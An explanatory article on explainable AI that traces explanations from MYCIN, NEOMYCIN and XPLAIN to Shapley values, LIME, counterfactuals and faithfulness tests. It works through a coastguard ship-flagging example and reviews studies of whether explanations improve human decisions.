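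Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, stating its strategies separately from its medical facts. One strategy was to pursue the common causes of a disease first, then the unusual ones. The work took many hours with the original rule authors, who had to help reconstruct what their clauses were for. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later described the justifications more modestly, as design rationales produced after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

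### Keeping the reasons used to build the program

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, tried to build a system that kept its justifications from the start. It advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess, and recommended lower doses for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug.

In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the existing program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which the program could have explained. Others were unsure what its terms meant, such as whether "stable" kidney function could be stable but abnormal. One asked why the dose should be reduced temporarily. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program had no way of giving that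 answer.

The program produced its explanations by translating its code and the traces from running it. When a user asked why it had asked for a patient's calcium level, it answered that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Other explanations included bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list. The programmer had known the medical reasons for the steps, but the code could run without them. Swartout compared the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

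Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore had an automatic programmer write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so. It started with two kinds of knowledge:

- **Facts about causes.** Low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and so can too much digitalis.
- **Principles of treatment.** If something found in a patient can cause the same danger as a drug, give less of the drug.

The automatic programmer combined these to write a step that checks the patient's potassium and reduces the dose if it is low. The record linked that step to the principle and facts behind it. When a user typed "why?" at the potassium question, XPLAIN could explain that low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. At the next question, about calcium, it gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity to potassium. Labels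 on the bookkeeping steps let XPLAIN leave them out of its explanations.

Programmers can also write a justification next to each piece of code, but someone may later change the code without updating the text. XPLAIN avoids this inconsistency by deriving the program and its justification from the same knowledge. If the causal facts in that knowledge were wrong, however, the advice and the reason for it would both be wrong, much as the analyst's chart and database both showed an outdated cable route.

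### What physicians said they wanted

Earlier surveys had asked physicians about computers in general and produced mixed results, from little interest in 1968 to support in 1972. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a study first published in 1981, asked 146 physicians specifically about systems that give clinical advice. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements from −2 to +2, with positive scores for those they considered important. These are some of the averages:

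| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 items. The negative ratings mean that physicians didn't demand perfection, not that they were indifferent to accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a system as good as a human expert if it could also explain itself.

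The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, most of whom didn't reply. Even so, the ratings varied little between groups of physicians, including those with and without computing experience. Shortliffe had developed MYCIN, so he had a stake in the results.

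The survey does not show what kind of explanation physicians wanted. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, but persuasive explanations can lead users to rely too much on a system. Wallis and Shortliffe criticised MYCIN for not adapting its explanations to the aims or characteristics of the person asking.

### Why this and not that

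The computer scientist Tim Miller drew on philosophy and psychology to describe what people expect of an explanation. The National Academies committee cites his view that systems like MYCIN relied on too narrow an idea of a good explanation. In Miller's account, why-questions are **contrastive**: people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. A good answer cites what made the difference and can leave out what the two cases share. The analyst who asks "Why an aircraft?" may mean "Why not a boat?", and citing the ship's silent transponder would not answer that question.

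MYCIN could explain why it had rejected streptococcus, but it didn't compare two possibilities that were still open. It rated one organism at 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for bacteroides. When asked how it knew the organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules and added that the doctor had suggested *E. coli* at 0.3 in answer to an earlier question. If the 0.74 included that suggestion, as seems likely, the rules alone would have brought *E. coli* to only about 0.63, and the doctor's suggestion would have put it ahead of bacteroides. The trace contained everything needed to work this out, but MYCIN left that to the doctor.

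Miller also argues that explanations are **selective**. People want only the one or two causes of an event that matter most for their question. Chakraborti and colleagues object to "soliloquies", long accounts of everything that led the system to its conclusion. Their own method explains only where a person's picture of the task differs from the robot's. The National Academies committee warns that such accounts give people more than they want to know, or reasoning they can't follow. The criticism fits the digitalis adviser's lists of bookkeeping better than it fits WHY, which showed one rule at a time and let the doctor stop.

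However, an explanation that gives only some of the causes can mislead. If the analyst's system calls a ship a threat only when its certainty exceeds 0.6, a short explanation might mention only the slow approach and the hidden identity, because Rule 1 contributes most. But Rule 1 alone gives a certainty of just 0.56, so the system would not have raised an alert without the earlier stop over another cable. The system still needs the full trace to select the causes that made the difference, even if the analyst never reads it.

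## A classifier that flags a ship: tracing a score to its inputs

Suppose a learned classifier replaces the analyst's rules. Its developers trained it on the records of thousands of past ships, some of which damaged a cable. It turns a new ship's record into a score between 0 and 1 and flags the ship if the score is at least 0.50. Tonight's ship scores 0.80. If the analyst types WHY, as MYCIN's users could, the system has no rule to print.

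A computer can trace the 0.80 score by logging every multiplication that led to it, but nobody could make sense of the log. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two formulas for the rent of a flat. The first is 2.1 times the area plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms plus 500, so anyone can see that bigger flats cost more. The second calculates the rent from two intermediate quantities, each combining area and bedrooms. Multiplying it out shows that the rent falls as the area grows, which is very easy to miss in the original form. A deep neural network can have millions of intermediate quantities.

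A post-hoc method can still trace how the output depends on the inputs by changing the ship's record and rerunning the classifier. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* that some post-hoc methods need no other access to the classifier. These methods work on almost any classifier, including one whose supplier keeps its workings secret.

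### The analyst in DARPA's programme

Much of the research on explaining learned models goes back to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its motivating example is an intelligence analyst, much like the coastguard analyst, who needs to understand why software has recommended some activity for further investigation. The software often raises false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out, and its models can become outdated without warning.

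DARPA acknowledged that early AI systems could produce a trace of their inference steps, but considered them too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. It suggested three strategies for learned models:

- **Deep explanation.** Change a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or train a second network to generate explanations.
- **Interpretable models.** Learn a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules.
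- **Model induction.** Treat the model as a black box, experiment on it and infer a simpler model that approximates it.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year programme that began in May 2017. Eleven teams were building explainable systems, another team was studying the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The plan was to test each system on users with full, partial and no explanations, and to compare it with a conventional system that could not explain itself.

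One of the 11 teams, led by the company Charles River Analytics, found that a system may have no reasons worth reporting. Druce and colleagues, who were part of that team, trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar. It dodged enemies at the last moment and usually finished most of the first level. The researchers wanted to generate explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have kept going". But when they changed the situation, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern.

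After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent rather than their explanation method. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when there were no enemies left to avoid. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and the researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so. Training on varied situations helped. In another game, after training on 10,000 variants, one algorithm coped with 90 per cent of new variants and another with 80 per cent.

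The analyst's classifier might likewise have memorised particular ships. Many post-hoc methods would still produce a list of reasons for its score, so developers need to test the classifier on unfamiliar ships before explaining its scores.

When the programme ended, Hu, Tunison and colleagues gathered its code, data and reports in a public toolkit, described in *XAITK* (2021). The toolkit is now part of a Defense Department programme for testing AI, where it helps people inspect image classifiers, according to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, a company that develops the toolkit.

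### Dividing the score among three inputs

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the classifier uses only three facts about a ship: a gap in its transponder signal (A), slow speed (B) and a suspicious ownership record (C). Removing a fact means replacing it with the value for a typical ship, which has its transponder on, travels at normal speed and has a clear ownership record. Running the classifier on every combination gives eight scores:

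| Facts present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

How much of the 0.80 is due to the transponder gap? On an otherwise typical ship the gap adds 0.20, but on a slow ship it adds 0.50. **Shapley values**, which come from game theory, settle the matter by averaging. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of what he or she adds to every possible group of colleagues. Here, the facts are the employees and the score is the profit:

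φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φ(i) is the share of fact i, and n is the number of facts. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when only those facts are present. With three facts, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if it contains one fact and 1/3 if it contains two. For the transponder gap:

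1/3 × (0.30 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.40 − 0.15) + 1/3 × (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.375

The weights come from imagining that the facts arrive one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Listing what each fact adds on arrival gives all three shares:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
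| B, C, A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.075** |

The shares add up to 0.70, the difference between this ship's score and a typical ship's. The analyst learns that the transponder gap accounts for over half of this difference, and the ownership record for about a tenth.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used version called SHAP. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with these three properties:

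- **Local accuracy.** The shares and the starting score add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness.** A fact that is absent gets no share.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever other facts are present, its share does not fall.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, because three facts need eight runs of the classifier but 30 would need more than a billion. Chen and colleagues compare methods that sample combinations instead, so the shares can vary slightly from one calculation to the next. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees.

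### What would have cancelled the flag

The analyst may care less about shares than about why the classifier flagged this ship at all. A **counterfactual explanation** answers by giving a change to the inputs that would have changed the output:

| Fact removed | Remaining score | Flag at 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| A: transponder gap | 0.25 | No |
| B: slow speed | 0.40 | No |
| C: ownership record | 0.70 | Yes |

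The classifier would not have flagged the ship if either the transponder gap or the slow speed had been absent, but it would still have done so without the ownership record.

She could not have worked this out from the shares. Subtracting the 0.25 share for slow speed from 0.80 leaves 0.55, which is still above the threshold, but the actual score without slow speed is 0.40. The transponder gap and slow speed together add 0.30 more than the sum of what each adds alone. The Shapley calculation splits this extra 0.30 equally between them, but all of it disappears when either one is removed.

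The counterfactual is therefore the better guide for deciding what to check. If the analyst finds that either the gap or the speed is wrong, the classifier would no longer flag the ship, so she can leave the ownership record until morning. But the counterfactual does not show that the gap contributed more than the speed, or that the ownership record contributed anything.

Neither explanation can establish whether the transponder was off, because a faulty receiver on the coast could have left the same gap in the record the classifier received. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of calculation changes values in the computer, not the things they represent. If the crew switched the transponder back on, the score would fall, but the ship's anchor would be just as dangerous to the cable. Both explanations would also look just as convincing if the score of 0.80 were a mistake, and neither would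 help the analyst choose between an aircraft and a boat.

Choosing which counterfactual to show becomes hard with more inputs. Druce and colleagues found that there were almost always many different changes that could alter their agent's decision, some large and to one condition, others small and to several. They cite a philosophers' example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have watered them, but people blame only the gardener. Druce and colleagues regarded automating that judgement as an open research problem.

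The inputs may also be too detailed for a useful counterfactual. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, people might want to know whether brighter clothing would have helped, but the system's inputs are pixels. Druce and colleagues therefore trained a separate causal model on concepts that people use. This makes the explanation easier to read, but its accuracy depends on how well the causal model matches the original.

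### A simple model fitted around one ship

A **local surrogate** is a simple model that imitates a complex one for cases close to the one in question. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Lundberg and Lee summarise how it works:

1. Make many altered versions of the case.
2. Run the original model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the versions closest to the original case.
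4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty for complexity.

Suppose a developer fits a weighted sum to tonight's ship and the three versions with one fact removed. The weights are 0.55 for the transponder gap, 0.40 for slow speed and 0.10 for the ownership record. This surrogate is accurate only close to the original ship. It correctly predicts the score when any one fact is removed, but it gives a ship with none of the three facts an impossible score of −0.25.

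If the developer uses all eight combinations and counts them equally, the weights become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.075, which happen to match the Shapley values in this example. The classifier has not changed, so the difference comes entirely from how far from the ship's own inputs the developer sampled. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its weighting by rule of thumb, and they derive a weighting that always produces Shapley values.

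### What it means to remove an input

Shapley values avoid that choice but require the developer to choose what replaces a removed fact. The replacement values are called the **baseline**, and in the ship example they describe a typical ship. If the developer instead uses a typical fishing boat, which is also slow, then slow speed is present in every comparison. Its share drops from 0.25 to zero, and the share for the transponder gap rises from 0.375 to 0.525. Each result is correct for its own baseline, but an analyst who saw only the second could conclude that speed played no part in the flag, even though the same ship at normal speed would not have been flagged.

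Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary a baseline can be with an example in which a model uses a person's gender and the baseline is zero for every input. For the same man and the same model, being male has no effect on the prediction if men are coded as 0, but lowers it by 10 if men are coded as 1.

To avoid relying on one baseline, developers often average over many real cases. They then have to decide what to do about inputs that tend to occur together. Suppose the classifier ignores ownership, but every ship in the data with a transponder gap also has a suspicious ownership record, and no other ship does. There are two common methods:

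- **Marginal Shapley values** replace a removed fact with values from other ships, regardless of the facts that remain. The ownership record gets no share, because changing it never changes the score.
- **Conditional Shapley values** use only replacements that fit the facts that remain. Knowing the ownership record then reveals the gap, so the two facts get equal shares.

The conditional method can therefore assign importance to a variable the model never used. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it was correlated with measurements the model did use, such as arm circumference.

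The marginal method has the opposite weakness. It may test combinations that never occur, such as a suspicious ownership record without a transponder gap, and the classifier's output for these may mean little. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal method for finding out how a model works, and the conditional method for finding out what information its output depends on. The analyst checking a flag needs the marginal method because she wants to know which entries in the record the classifier used. An auditor might need the conditional method if they suspect that the classifier discriminates against ships from one country through inputs correlated with nationality.

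### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution method divides an output among the inputs, as Shapley values and LIME do. When these methods disagree, no single test shows which is most faithful, and researchers use several tests that measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, includes a test of whether the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Shapley values pass by definition, but the narrow surrogate's weights fail because they add up to 1.05 instead of 0.70.

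Another test is whether an explanation predicts how the score changes when the inputs change. If the test removes one fact at a time, the ranking of the explanations reverses. The narrow surrogate is exactly right, while the Shapley value for the transponder gap predicts a fall of 0.375 when the score falls by 0.55.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such conflicts, including those between two popular measures. **Comprehensiveness** is how far the output falls when the inputs named in the explanation are removed, and **sufficiency** is how far it falls when only those inputs are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Suppose the analyst's system gives only the transponder gap as its reason. Removing the gap lowers the score by 0.55, which supports the explanation, but keeping only the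 gap lowers it by 0.50, which counts against it. Together, these results show that the gap was necessary for the flag but not enough to cause it.

Tests of this kind also need a baseline, which replaces the inputs they remove. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that when tests remove or restore inputs in order of importance, the ranking of methods depends heavily on the baseline. A developer could choose one that favours a preferred method, perhaps without realising it.

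All this stems from the lack of a correct answer to compare with. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that most measures therefore compare methods only roughly with one another and don't show how good any of them is. It proposes unit tests, which in software engineering are small checks with known answers. A method that fails on a simple model deserves little trust on a complex one, though passing does not prove that it will work there.

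*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a language model and measured the effects. The importance that SHAP gave to a feature had a modest correlation with the size of its effect, about 0.26 to 0.28, and a correlation close to zero with the effect's direction. In one part of the experiment, the weights of a simple linear classifier indicated direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. These figures don't apply to a classifier with three inputs, but they are a reason not to assume that SHAP's mathematical properties make it faithful in every setting.

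No single test can therefore certify an explanation as faithful for every purpose. An attribution needs to come with its baseline and the question it is meant to answer. For a narrow question, such as whether the flag depends on the transponder gap, the analyst's system can replace the gap with another value, rerun the classifier and report the new score. The result is exact for that value.

### Whether to explain a black box at all

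The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model could do the job. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can see how it reaches its output.

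The three-input classifier flags a ship only when the transponder gap and slow speed are both present, so the single rule "flag any slow ship with a transponder gap" would flag exactly the same ships. The analyst could read the rule, apply it herself and explain it to the duty officer. The ownership record never affects the flag, even though it received a share of the score.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. DARPA's call for proposals described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated it with a graph that showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique. Rudin called the graph fictional. She argued that for structured data with meaningful inputs, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once developers prepare the data properly. Gunning and Aha themselves call the graph "notional",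 so it is not evidence for either side. Cabour and colleagues accept that interpretable models can give more faithful explanations, but report that more complex models have outperformed them.

The accuracy dispute can only be settled case by case. A classifier that uses three yes-or-no facts is easy to turn into a rule, but one that works from raw radar images may have no short equivalent. The coastguard could train an interpretable model on the same records and compare the two models' errors before accepting that it needs the black box.

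Other objections concern access and secrecy rather than accuracy. If the coastguard has bought a classifier that it cannot replace or inspect, it can only use post-hoc methods. Cabour and colleagues add that revealing how a system works can help people to game it. A captain who knew the rule could avoid being flagged by speeding up slightly. This is a reason to keep the rule from captains, but the coastguard can still show it to the analyst.

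Some researchers are also trying to build interpretability into large models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effects of changing the inputs, and the model must have been trained to handle such changes. Gradient-based methods fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, whereas people ask about larger ones. Methods that replace inputs with a baseline fail the second because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. One remedy is to hide parts of the input during training. The developers of the ship classifier could do this by blanking out entries in some training records, so that the model is also trained on cases where a transponder reading is missing.

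Even a fully readable model may not tell the analyst why its rules make sense. The rule about slow ships with transponder gaps leaves out its justification, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did. A learned rule may never have had one, because the training data contained only the pattern. The analyst would have to ask someone who knows about ships and cables for the reason behind it.

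## Do people decide better when the advice is explained?

An analyst who knows why the system recommends sending an aircraft won't necessarily make a better decision. Suppose she decides 100 times whether to send one, and the system's advice is right 80 times. Because there are only two options, she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice.

When advice is explained, the person receiving it accepts more of the right advice (95 per cent, up from 85) but rejects less of the wrong advice (30 per cent, down from 60).

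| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **82** |

The explanations have made the analyst more willing to accept the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong, so she now catches half as many of its errors. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would still count the explanations as a small success.

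Whether the explanations help her depends on how often the advice is right. If it were right only 60 times in 100, the same habits would lead her to 75 correct decisions without explanations and 69 with them. She would do equally well either way if the advice were right 75 per cent of the time.

Whether explanations help also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the table, she makes eight fewer needless rejections with explanations but accepts six more errors. If an accepted error does over a third more harm than a needless rejection, she is better off without the explanations, even though she makes more correct decisions with them.

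### When people and the AI are about equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that explanations had raised people's accuracy in the earlier studies they reviewed by persuading them to agree with an AI that was much more accurate than they were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent. Anything that persuaded people to agree with that AI more often would have improved their accuracy, but letting the AI decide alone would have improved results more.

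Bansal and colleagues were looking for **complementary performance**, where the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants classified beer reviews or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for getting over 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

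The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some worked without the AI. Others saw its recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw one of these kinds of explanation:

- **Top answer.** The display gave the reasons for the recommended answer only.
- **Top two answers.** It also gave reasons for the next most likely answer.
- **Adaptive.** It explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

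For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words, which the researchers found with LIME, the local surrogate method. Some participants saw phrases chosen by a person instead. For the LSAT questions, people wrote all the explanations as short arguments.

On the beer reviews, unassisted people scored 82 per cent. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they scored 89 per cent, which is complementary performance because it also beat the AI's 84 per cent. With an added explanation of the top answer, they scored 88 per cent. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. The experiment did not test a recommendation without confidence, so explanations might still improve on a recommendation alone.

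The overall difference was small because two larger effects partly offset each other. Explaining the AI's top answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when the AI was wrong, much as in the analyst's table.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its top answer were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the reviews the AI got wrong were mostly ones that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's mistakes and start to rely on it less.

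The adaptive explanations made people less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who distrusted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves, and the display did not warn them of mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their effect. On the beer reviews, 53 per cent found the human-chosen adaptive explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for the AI's own, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

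### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

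Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give both less attention and look instead at whether people or the AI are better at the task and how to divide it. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

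One of the pooled experiments shows this with the same display and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an experienced analyst might gain from a mediocre AI, while a novice with an excellent AI might do best to follow its advice.

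The average effect of explanations is near zero, possibly because helpful explanations in some experiments cancelled out misleading ones in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

Their later analysis of experiments with generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), did find that the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the figures, giving 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

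This result is uncertain because the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory. If the AI was better than the people, explanations that merely persuaded people to follow it would also produce a larger gain over people working alone. The analysis left out rule-based advisers and simple classifiers, so its result may not apply to systems like MYCIN or the ship classifier.

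### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why so many experiments found no benefit. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of checking it. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

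Researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 per cent of the time. In the explanation condition, the display also highlighted a path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Solving a maze that large takes a long search, while checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker.

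Later experiments changed the effort and the reward:

- **Harder explanations.** The display listed the path as directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace for themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.
- **Easier explanations.** The path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version.
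- **Higher rewards.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

The results fit the theory well, but the mazes made it easier than most tasks do to detect wrong advice from its explanation. Every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible path, so anyone who followed the path would find the error. The ship classifier's explanations contain no such visible error when its score is wrong.

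The analyst's system could still do something similar for some of its claims. For example, it could support a claim that no patrol boat can arrive within six hours by listing each boat's distance and speed, which she can check in a minute. But a claim that the transponder gap contributed 0.375 to the score gives her nothing comparable to check.

### What counts as checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation itself, and that knowing how the AI reached its answer is not enough.

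They support this with a table of 29 task results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, including the mazes, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where they judged that it did not, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the other three, people had also achieved complementary performance with only the AI's recommendations and confidence.

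The split is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies had been published, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction tested in advance. Vasconcelos and colleagues come closer to such a test because they registered most of their maze hypotheses before collecting the data.

Fok and Weld describe two ways in which an explanation of the AI's reasoning can fail to help:

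- **The reason is plausible but the answer is wrong.** The system flags a slow ship with a silent transponder, which sounds sensible, but the ship is a trawler with a broken radio. The reason gives the analyst no cause for suspicion.
- **The reason is wrong but the answer is right.** The system cites an obviously mistaken ownership record for a ship that really is a threat. She may reject good advice, and even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch.

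What she can verify also depends on the question. In a maze, a valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, since there may be another way. Fok and Weld conjecture that to verify which of three exits is nearest, people would need to see the shortest path to each. The choice between an aircraft and a boat is similar, because the aircraft's arrival time is of little use to the analyst unless she also has the boat's.

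Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Whether a ship will damage a cable, for example, may depend on an anchor that slips an hour later. The analyst can check the facts and arithmetic behind the recommendation, but no explanation can remove that uncertainty.

The argument makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. Suppose the system recommends an aircraft because one is idle, but displays a different reason, that no boat can arrive in time. The explanation is unfaithful, but if the person deciding checks the duty roster and confirms that no boat can get there, she still has a sound reason to prefer the aircraft. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help people learn what a system can do and help developers find its faults. Someone who depends on the system every night also needs to know what it can do.

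Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They call it **outcome-graded reliance**, because nobody can tell whether a person relied appropriately until the outcome is known. They prefer **strategy-graded reliance**, which means accepting advice when the adviser can be expected to do better than the person. If the analyst is right 60 per cent of the time and the system is right 99.999 per cent of the time, she is sensible to follow it, even on a night when it is wrong.

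Good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In their example, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations let them recognise every correct answer. They accept those and do the rest themselves. If one is 80 per cent accurate alone and the other 50 per cent, their results are:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

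Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but one makes far better decisions. This can't happen in the analyst's two-option case, because rejecting wrong advice leaves only the right answer. When she can choose between an aircraft, a boat and a radio call, she may know that the advice is wrong and still not know which of the other two to choose.

### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that decision-support systems should stop making recommendations and instead present evidence for and against each option, leaving the decision to the person. He calls this hypothesis-driven approach **evaluative AI**. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls the older, recommendation-driven approach "recommend and defend".

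The analyst might suggest her own hypothesis, that the ship is a harmless trawler, and ask for the evidence for and against it. She would not see a recommendation such as "Send a patrol aircraft". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images that shows users the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

That tool uses a measure called the **weight of evidence**. In its standard form, it compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

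weight = log [ P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false) ]

Suppose 40 per cent of threatening ships have a silent transponder, compared with 10 per cent of harmless ones. The ratio is 4, so a silent transponder has a weight of +2 (the base-2 logarithm of 4) in favour of a threat. If 20 per cent of threatening ships and 80 per cent of harmless ones have a clear ownership record, such a record has a weight of −2. If the two facts are independent among both threatening and harmless ships, their weights add up to zero, and together they leave the analyst's estimate of the threat unchanged. The display would show her that the evidence conflicts, which a single score near the middle of the scale might not.

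Evaluative AI still depends on a trace because the system must work out how each fact bears on each option. Miller considers it a form of explainable AI and expects existing methods, such as feature importance and contrastive explanation, to supply much of the evidence.

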